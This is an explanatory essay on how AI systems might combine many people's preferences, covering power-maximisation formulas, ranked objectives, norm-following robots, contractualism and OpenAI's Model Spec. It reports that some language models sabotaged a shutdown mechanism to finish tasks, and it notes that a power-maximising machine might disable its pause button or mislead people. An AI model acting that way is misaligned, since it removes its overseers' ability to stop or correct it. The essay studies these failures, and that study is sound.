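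Suppose people care only about what the robot does after their demonstrations, not about the demonstrations themselves. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard then implies that any method without randomness that never gives anyone a reason to mislead the robot must either let one person decide or allow only two outcomes. Randomness adds little beyond lotteries over these two kinds of method, such as following a person picked at random.

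Lying is less attractive if people have to live with their own demonstrations, as Bob does if he sits in a room at 26°C. Suppose three people vote on three options, and Ann's utilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The other two vote for her second and third choices. If Ann votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her. If she votes for her second choice, it wins, which is worth 0.4, so she does better by lying. But if she also experiences whatever she votes for, an honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a lie is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. For this voting rule, Fickinger and colleagues calculated that the share of possible preferences that can make lying worthwhile falls from a third to a ninth.

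The incentive to lie disappears completely only if the demonstrations count far more than the robot's own actions. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a person who lies loses at least 1 during the demonstration and gains at most 10 afterwards, so honesty is always best if the demonstration counts more than ten times as much. People would then have to run the heating themselves for at least eleven days for every day the system ran it, which would make the system safe from manipulation but not very useful.

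Honest demonstrations also don't reveal enough about people's preferences. Suppose Ann values A at 0.55 and C at 0.45, while Bob values B at 0.55 and C at 0.45. If each demonstrates only a favourite, the robot sees A and B but never C, which has the highest total. Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that refuses to carry out the same choice twice for the same person, so that people also show their second and third choices. They prove a limit on how much welfare this method can lose, but only by assuming that each person's utilities add up to 1, which is another way of comparing people by convention. The designer must still choose between maximizing the sum of utilities and maximizing the minimum, and a sum also requires setting the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

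### Maximising people's power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a machine that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. It doesn't try to learn what anyone wants, because people's preferences change and can seldom be identified from their behaviour.

A goal here is an event, such as being at the station by noon. Let V(g) be the probability that a person would achieve goal g if they tried, given what they know, the mistakes they make and what others are likely to do. The person's power is

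W = log₂ X, where X = Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the person's possible goals, and ζ is a number above 1. With ζ = 2, someone who is sure to achieve whichever of four goals they try for has X = 4 and a power of 2 bits. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, X falls to 4 × 0.25 = 1 and power falls to zero, so the machine has a reason to make people's options reliable. A utility monster can't dominate the calculation by wanting things more intensely, because V(g) is a probability and can't exceed 1.

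To combine people, the machine gives each moment the value

U = −(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)^η

and maximises the expected discounted sum of these values. Suppose Ann and Bob can each choose between two goals. The sum in brackets is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the machine takes away Ann's choice, her term rises to 1, and the total is then above 1 however many options Bob gets in return. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to protect everyone's last choice in this way. The exponent η, slightly above 1, discourages the machine from making people powerless now in exchange for more power later. The machine also sometimes picks actions other than the one that scores best, because maximising an imperfect measure too hard could damage whatever the measure leaves out.

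Much of the resulting behaviour looks sensible. The machine offers a shorter menu to a person who makes more mistakes with a longer one. If a person's chance of picking the intended item from k options is e³/(e³ + k − 1), the best menu has about 19 options. In a simple model with a 10% error rate, the machine asks for confirmation twice before obeying a command. The machine also has a reason to label its buttons and stick to the labels, because the formula assumes that people expect the worst action the machine hasn't ruled out.

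Other incentives are undesirable. A machine that estimates that it is very helpful might disable its own pause button, because people can do less while it is paused. It might also mislead people about one another's intentions if false expectations would help them coordinate.

The only experiment involved one simulated human behind a locked door on a small grid. In all five training runs, the machine learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. This supports the individual measure in a very simple setting. Because there was only one human, the experiment couldn't test how the formula trades off one person's power against another's.

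Under this proposal, the AI doesn't need to learn people's preferences and has much less reason to manipulate them, because changing what Ana wants doesn't change how many goals she could achieve. But the designer still has to make judgements about welfare when choosing which goals to count. When choices are independent, their power in bits adds up, so a choice among 1,000 breakfast cereals counts for about 10 bits and a choice between staying in a bad job and leaving it counts for 1. A designer who finds that absurd has to group the cereals together or give the job more weight, and either change requires a judgement about what matters in a life.

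The formula also needs a fixed list of people. Each person adds a positive term to the sum in brackets, and a larger sum lowers U. If the list could change, the machine would have a reason to prevent births, however powerful the children would become, and it would gain from a death if the dead person were then removed from the list. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their approach, like others, does not settle how to compare populations or who counts as human.

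### Ranked objectives

A designer may be unwilling to say how much convenience is worth a small risk to someone's life. The continuity axiom requires an answer, because it rules out putting safety strictly first. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms can still maximise expected utility, but its utilities may be lists of numbers instead of single numbers. The agent compares the first entries of two lists, looks at the second entries only if the first are equal, and so on, as a dictionary orders words. Such preferences are called lexicographic.

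Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show when two numbers are enough. Suppose one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. The agent then compares the probability of avoiding that outcome first, and expected utility in the remaining cases second. A delivery robot might have these routes:

| Route | Risk of hitting someone | Minutes |
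| --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 0 | 30 |
| Middle | 0.1% | 20 |
| Short | 2% | 12 |

A robot that ranks safety first takes the long route, and would still do so if it took 30 days. A robot with a constraint, such as a maximum risk of 0.5%, takes the middle route. So does a robot that adds a penalty of 500 minutes multiplied by the risk, because the middle route then has the lowest total (20.5 minutes, against 30 and 22). With a penalty of 20,000 minutes it would take the long route, but the designer has to know the routes to be sure that the penalty is large enough. Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption about discounting, a ranked objective always has one deterministic policy that is best from every starting point. Under a constraint, the best policy may require the robot to act at random and may depend on where it starts.

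The drawback is that the second objective only breaks ties. Nearly everything a robot does slightly changes the risk to somebody. If two routes had risks of 0.1000% and 0.1001%, a robot that put safety first would take the first route however much longer it was, even if the difference came from an error in its estimates. If a health service put survival first and total welfare second, nobody would have to decide how many headaches are as bad as a death. But it would treat no headaches while it could still spend the money on reducing anyone's risk of dying, and it would still need a way to choose between one person's survival and another's. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that ranked objectives suit only goals that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon.

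Some designers let the robot ignore small differences in the first objective, but this can make its preferences circular. Suppose the robot ignores differences in risk of up to 0.1 percentage points, and the short route's risk is 0.2% instead of 2%. The robot then prefers the middle route to the long one and the short route to the middle one, because each is faster, but it prefers the long route to the short one because the long route is safer.

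Obedience to a shutdown order may be the best case for a strict ranking. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) recount an experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. If obeying the order is worth 100 points, a machine that maximises a single total will disobey for a task worth 101. Assigning more points to obedience only raises the number a task must exceed, so Benavoli and colleagues rank obeying the order above every task. The top rank must also include not tampering with the button beforehand, because a machine that ranks obedience first and its task second satisfies the first objective equally well whether or not the order comes, and the second still gives it a reason to hide the button.

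### Leaving some outcomes unranked

Benavoli and colleagues also want to drop completeness, the axiom that requires an agent to compare every pair of options. Annotators for language models usually have to pick one of two answers, even if they can't compare them. Jane, the electrician who can't compare singing with being an astronaut, might pick singing one day and being an astronaut the next. A machine that assumes complete preferences will conclude that she often makes mistakes. In the off-switch game, that is a reason not to ask her. Ana's vacuum, for example, stops asking once it estimates that she errs more than 39% of the time. If people can say that they can't compare two options, the machine doesn't have to treat their uncertainty as error.

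A designer can use the same idea to avoid choosing a single social welfare function. The machine keeps several and prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose one function is the sum of people's welfare and the other is the minimum, and the options are X, which gives Alice 11 and Bob 1, Y, which gives them 4 each, and Z, which gives them 7 and 3. The two functions rank these options in opposite orders, so the machine can't prefer any of the three to another. It can still reject an option that gives each of them 3, because Y is better by both functions.

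This removes the need to settle a moral dispute before building the machine, but the machine still has to do something when its rules disagree. Adding more rules makes it less likely to override anyone's values, but also reduces the number of pairs of options it can rank. When its rules disagree, it could ask a person, who would then have to settle the dispute case by case. It could also choose at random, which could give Bob 1 when he might have had 4. If it leaves things as they are by default, the result depends on where it starts. For example, if X is already in place, the machine will keep it and Bob will stay at 1.

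## Norms, trust and agreed roles in place of a common utility

Some researchers want AI systems to follow norms instead of maximising a measure of everyone's welfare. A norm is a rule that members of a society expect one another to keep. For example, drivers follow a norm when they stop at red lights without working out whether stopping is best for everyone.

### Kuipers's argument from trust

People usually treat ethics as the foundation of good behaviour, and trust as reliance on that behaviour. Kuipers starts instead from what a society needs in order to prosper, and works back to ethics in four steps:

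- Cooperation: a society gets its resources from its members' efforts, and people produce far more together than alone, for example by dividing up work or sharing costs.
- Trust: a partner can exploit anyone who cooperates, by contributing too little or taking too much. People cooperate willingly only if they trust their partners not to.
- Norms: people can trust strangers if nearly everyone follows known rules, such as keeping promises and not stealing.
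- Robots: machines will join society as drivers and carers, so they should follow its norms and earn people's trust by doing so consistently.

Suppose a joint project earns you 10 if your partner is honest and costs you 30 if your partner cheats. You should join only if the chance of honesty is above 75%. If a norm against cheating raises that chance from 70% to 95%, the project's expected value to you rises from −2 to 8. People who trust each other also spend less on locks and guards.

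*Trust and Cooperation* acknowledges an exception to the second step, since a credible threat of punishment can secure cooperation without trust. But it adds that people mostly behave well voluntarily. Robots may be easier than people to control through punishment, because a court can fine the manufacturer.

Kuipers illustrates the third step with traffic. Until the early twentieth century, people could drive anywhere on the road, so they had to go slowly and still had frequent accidents. Keeping to one side made travel faster and safer for everyone. This norm is easy to follow because even a selfish driver wants to be on the same side as everyone else. Keeping a junction clear is harder, because a driver who blocks it gets home slightly sooner but delays many other people. A robot that optimized only its owner's journey would keep to the agreed side of the road but block the junction.

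A robot that maximised everyone's welfare would keep the junction clear, but Kuipers sees other problems with it. Caring for one's own family can do less good than using the same resources to help strangers in greater need. A care robot with this objective might therefore leave an old man alone whenever somebody else needed it more, so he couldn't rely on it even if each absence did more good than harm.

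Kuipers still justifies norms by how they contribute to society's welfare, but on his account the robot doesn't have to calculate that welfare before each action.

### Fast rules, learned cases and slower calculation

A robot that follows norms often has to decide quickly. It also has to keep learning, because it faces more kinds of situations than anyone can list in advance. Kuipers thinks no single ethical theory meets these demands, so he combines methods from three theories.

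| Method | Related theory | When the robot uses it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules, such as "don't kill" | Deontology, the ethics of duty | Immediately | Exceptions and unintended consequences |
| Remembered cases | Virtue ethics, which compares good conduct to a skill | Immediately | Needs many correctly labelled cases |
| Calculating effects on welfare | Utilitarianism | Afterwards | Too slow for urgent decisions |

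A case consists of a situation, the action somebody took, the situation that resulted, and a verdict of good or bad. In Kuipers's example, a robot meets two people in conflict. It recalls a case judged bad, in which one person killed another in a fight, and a case judged good, in which two people settled an argument. The robot rules out killing and looks for a way to make the conflict more like the settled argument.

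It could store the first case as a detailed memory, as a story like that of Cain and Abel, or as the rule "Thou shalt not kill". The rule matches more situations than the memory but is worse at distinguishing killings that people judge differently, such as murder and self-defence.

After acting, the robot evaluates the result and stores it as a new case. When it has enough similar cases, it can condense them into a rule. It also explains its decisions to people, who can correct it. Robots might be able to copy this expertise from one another, which people can't do.

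The verdicts are the difficult part. Suppose overtaking on a blind bend causes a crash once in a thousand times. If the car judges each case by what happened, there is about a 99% chance that ten remembered cases will all have the verdict "good". The car needs to judge the decision by its expected harm instead. So the slow stage still needs a measure of welfare, although the car no longer has to apply it in a fraction of a second. Kuipers lists computing the verdicts among the open problems and presents the whole design as an untested sketch.

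He also cites an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which people in an emergency trusted a robot despite evidence that it was malfunctioning. A designer therefore can't treat people's trust as proof that a robot deserves it.

### The driving dilemma

In what Kuipers calls the Deadly Dilemma, a child runs in front of a driverless car, which must either hit her or crash and injure its passengers. The public has a reason to keep such cars off the road if they would hit the child, and people have a reason not to buy them if they would injure their passengers.

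A machine that maximised welfare would compare the two sets of injuries. Kuipers asks what the car could have done earlier. If the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If the child appears 12 metres ahead, it will still be travelling at about 40 km/h when it reaches her. From 30 km/h, it would stop in about 9 metres and nobody would be hurt. Driving past a 100-metre row of parked cars at the lower speed takes less than five extra seconds.

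Near misses are much more common than true dilemmas, so a car can learn from them by looking for an earlier choice that would have avoided the danger. It might learn, for instance, to slow down when a ball bounces out from between parked cars, because a child may be chasing it. The Moral Machine, a 2018 study, asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Trust and Cooperation* criticizes the study for offering only two terrible options and leaving out the better choices a car could have made earlier.

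This is good advice for designing a car, but the wider model still contains a trade-off between safety and travel time. At 20 km/h the car would be safer still, and at walking pace it would hardly ever hurt anyone, but trips would take much longer. The people who set the speed limit, rather than the car, have to decide how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth.

Brakes can fail even on a car that drives carefully, so the designer needs a policy for the rare case where every option is bad. Human norms may not provide one. Kuipers cites a study by Malle and colleagues in which people judging such dilemmas blamed robots for not making the utilitarian choice but blamed humans for making it.

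Kuipers expects driverless cars to earn trust mainly through ordinary driving, by obeying traffic laws, signalling and taking turns. If many cars share the same ethical knowledge, each car's behaviour is evidence about all the others, so trust could grow quickly, but one bad decision could destroy trust in the whole fleet.

### Roles in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also recommend norms, but they start from what they see as a mistaken view of preferences. They challenge four theses that they find in much of the research on alignment:

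- Human behaviour: people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rationality: a rational agent maximises expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by this standard.
- One principal: a system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
- Several principals: a system aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences as far as possible.

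They dispute the first thesis by arguing that people construct their preferences from values, reasons and social norms, so preferences can be incomplete and can change. They dispute the second by arguing that an agent can avoid exploitation without a utility function, as Jane the electrician does, and that expected-utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. If preferences are only evidence of what people value, satisfying as many as possible may be the wrong goal, whether a system serves one person or everybody.

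Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people can usually say how much they would pay for a shorter journey. But a general assistant works across many parts of a person's life, where such exchange rates may not exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role. A tutoring program should help a student write an essay, even if the student would prefer the program to write it. Frank's care robot should refuse to help with burglaries because carers shouldn't help their patients steal, so it doesn't need to weigh the jeweller's loss against Frank's health.

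For general assistants, they suggest starting from the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and when two options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. It lets people's values change without manipulating them. It also respects people it doesn't work for, and may refuse to help someone harm them.

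Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already teaches models norms to some extent. When a developer asks which of two answers is more truthful, annotators apply a standard of truthfulness rather than report what they would enjoy reading. This makes it easier to defend giving each answer a single score, because people who disagree about a fact can't all be right. That argument helps less with judgements of harm. If most annotators don't notice an insult to a minority, counting everyone's judgement equally will teach the model that the insult is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to annotators from the groups most at risk.

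In some cases they would go further and allow a veto. Even if most users said they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, the copyright holders could still have the right to refuse.

They also doubt that anyone could build a single system to maximise everybody's combined preferences. It would have to infer the preferences of billions of people and coordinate production for all of them. Developers answer to investors and governments, so none has much incentive to build an impartial system. A failed attempt could also give its creators enormous power. Learning a limited set of norms is easier, and self-interested developers may accept norms that benefit them all. But a developer with a large lead has less to gain from an agreement, so this incentive may be weakest for the developers of the most powerful systems.

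### What people would agree to

Somebody still has to decide what a good tutor or assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to agree on these standards, an idea they take from contractualist ethics. In some versions of contractualism, an agreement is fair if everyone gains compared with a fair starting position. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, the right principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject.

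Scanlon's test can give a different answer from adding up welfare. Suppose night-time delivery drones save each of 10,000 households a minute but keep one woman awake. If we add up welfare, the saved minutes may outweigh her lost sleep. Under Scanlon's test, we compare her complaint with each household's separately, and hers is stronger because losing a night's sleep is worse than waiting an extra minute.

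People can't negotiate over every situation a machine might face, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it could follow norms people *would* agree to. They refer to research on virtual bargaining, in which people work out what they would agree to if they could discuss the matter. A machine could list the possible rules, estimate what each party would gain or lose under each one, discard those that somebody would refuse, and choose among the rest. They don't specify a formula for the last step, but Nash's product of gains is one candidate. With invented numbers, the rules for delivery robots on a pavement might look like this:

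| Rule | Company's gain | Residents' gain | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No robots (the fallback) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any time, any speed | 10 | −2 | Residents refuse |
| Walking pace, outside school hours | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Nights only | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The machine would choose walking pace outside school hours. As with any Nash bargain, the result depends on what each side gets without an agreement. If the company may already use the pavement as it likes, it gets 10 by doing so and will refuse every restriction.

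The conditions of the imagined agreement matter just as much. Harsanyi asked what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. If they maximised their own expected utility, they would choose whatever gives the highest average utility, which for a fixed population also gives the highest total. Asking what people would agree to can therefore lead back to maximising a social welfare function. John Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their place in society, but concluded that they would give priority to the worst-off.

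A predicted agreement isn't consent. If the company's own machine estimates what the residents would accept, the company has a reason to design it to predict that they would agree. An agreement based only on mutual benefit would also leave out hens and future people, who can't bargain, unless somebody represented their interests.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that when people can't agree, each group can use its own system if it barely affects outsiders. Where a system could seriously harm others, they hope people will at least agree on minimum safety standards, which should be easier than agreeing on a scale for ranking every outcome. That seems right for rules against obvious disasters, but it is less reassuring when one side profits from the harm and can carry on without an agreement.

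### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company revised it in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The revised Spec's five main values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

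Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an arrangement in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A model should look beyond the literal wording of a request, but it shouldn't replace the person's judgement with its own. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes an example about an angry email. The model can point out that the user may regret sending it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as the user's actual decision.

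OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ruled out any use of its models to facilitate very severe harms, such as crimes against humanity, and Mowshowitz reports that these limits haven't changed. Within those limits, a model should consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions, including their effects on other people's welfare, but OpenAI doesn't tell it to add up the benefits and harms to everyone and choose the action with the best total.

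OpenAI doesn't ask its models to maximise welfare. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If models decided which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society, OpenAI would have to settle a very wide range of moral questions. The October version of the Model Spec also warns that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency.

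The Spec is close to the proposal for role-based norms, especially since care includes following relevant social and professional norms. But OpenAI writes it, so it isn't an agreement among everyone affected. In October, for example, OpenAI moved the principle about controlling side effects to a level that users can override, according to Mowshowitz. The people who suffer a side effect may not be the users who agreed to it, although the Spec's firm limits on harm still protect them from the worst cases.

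The Spec also describes what OpenAI wants its models to do rather than what they actually do. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, says OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet the new version.

### When norms are unjust, conflict or run out

A robot waiter in a segregated restaurant could follow local norms by turning away Black customers. Kuipers's argument counts against segregation if segregation destroys enough trust and cooperation, but a society might grow rich by exploiting a minority. He notes that norms vary between societies and leaves the matter outside the scope of his article.

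He does describe how norms change. People explain and justify their decisions to one another, new views spread, and a society's consensus can shift quite suddenly. Robots that had learnt the old norms might slow this change, because thousands of copies would keep repeating them. The contractualist answer is stronger, since the customers the waiter turns away could reasonably reject the rule. But to apply that test, the robot or its designer has to judge what is reasonable, which takes more than learning what people usually do.

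Norms also conflict. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a glowing reference for a friend who wants to drive a school bus, and mentions that the friend drinks at work. Faithfulness to the user's intent favours writing the letter, but honesty and care for the children count against it. Mowshowitz observes that the Spec's five values often conflict like this. Ranking them would settle some conflicts, and worked examples could help with others. But he complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples teach a model little about hard cases. Kuipers's robot would have the same difficulty if it remembered only easy cases.

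A new situation may match no rule or case. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz argued that a purely rule-based approach "seems doomed" once AI systems become capable enough. Kuipers's hybrid partly addresses this problem, because the robot can adapt old cases and learn from the results. That works for a car that meets an unfamiliar kind of junction, but it is riskier for a system whose first mistake could be irreversible, because the slow stage would identify the mistake only after the damage was done.

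### Does choosing norms require a welfare standard?

If people can choose among several sets of norms, they need some way of telling which is best. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, had a program search for good rules in a simulated society. Six copies of the language model GPT-OSS-120B, in two teams, gathered resources for building projects over 40 turns. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so at most two could survive. The researchers scored each set of rules by

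0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

with a minimum of zero.

| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by the search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The search found specific rules, such as depositing resources immediately, that worked much better than general advice to be helpful. Communication fell from 62.2% to 0.9% of actions because agents that behaved predictably had little need to talk. This supports Kuipers's claim that clear norms help agents cooperate, at least in a small game with copies of one model.

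But the search needed a definition of a good society, and the researchers chose its three weights. Claude's rules scored higher than the general advice only because conflict had a low weight. If avoiding conflict counted more than about 2.3 times as much as productivity, the general advice would score higher. The rules found by the search would come first whatever the weights, because they matched or beat every other set on all three measures. A designer can therefore choose norms without deciding how to weigh different goods, but only when no other set does better on any measure.

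Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on a norm without sharing a scale of value. A shopkeeper and a pacifist may both support a ban on violence, the shopkeeper to protect trade and the pacifist on principle. Each still needs some view of what is good. Such agreement works well for norms that nearly everyone supports. When a norm helps some people and harms others, they have to decide whose objections are stronger, which usually involves comparing how much each person would lose.

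### Russell's defence of adding utilities

Gardels argued in *Human-Compatible AI*, an article in *Noema* magazine, that human values are too diverse for an AI to follow a single universal set. In a reply that Gardels published, Russell denies that maximising total utility means imposing one set of values on everyone. He proposes that a machine learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while allowing for uncertainty in its predictions. It could have a separate model of each of the world's billions of people. If it maximised the sum of their utilities, it would automatically respect their different values. An action that affected only Americans would reflect American preferences, and one that affected only Chinese people would reflect theirs. If an action affected both groups and they disagreed, somebody would have to make a trade-off, whether an AI system, the United Nations or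 God.

He is right that a sum can include any number of different values, and that norms don't remove trade-offs. A rule about noise at night favours either sleepers or party-goers, however people arrive at it. But the sum still needs a common scale and a utility function for everyone, including people like Jane.

Russell says that if someone's religion requires killing you, your right to life outweighs that belief "every time". As with Ben's wish to see his neighbour's café fail, limiting the weight of each person's belief wouldn't guarantee this, because enough believers could together outweigh your right. Only a rule that excludes such preferences, or puts your life strictly first, would protect you every time.

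A defender of maximising total welfare can answer, as Kuipers does about the surgeon, that people would learn of such killings and lose trust, which would lower the total. A machine maximising the total would then have reason to follow a firm norm against killing. But if the machine were certain that a killing would stay secret, it would count no loss of trust, and it could calculate that the killing would raise the total even though the norm still forbade it.
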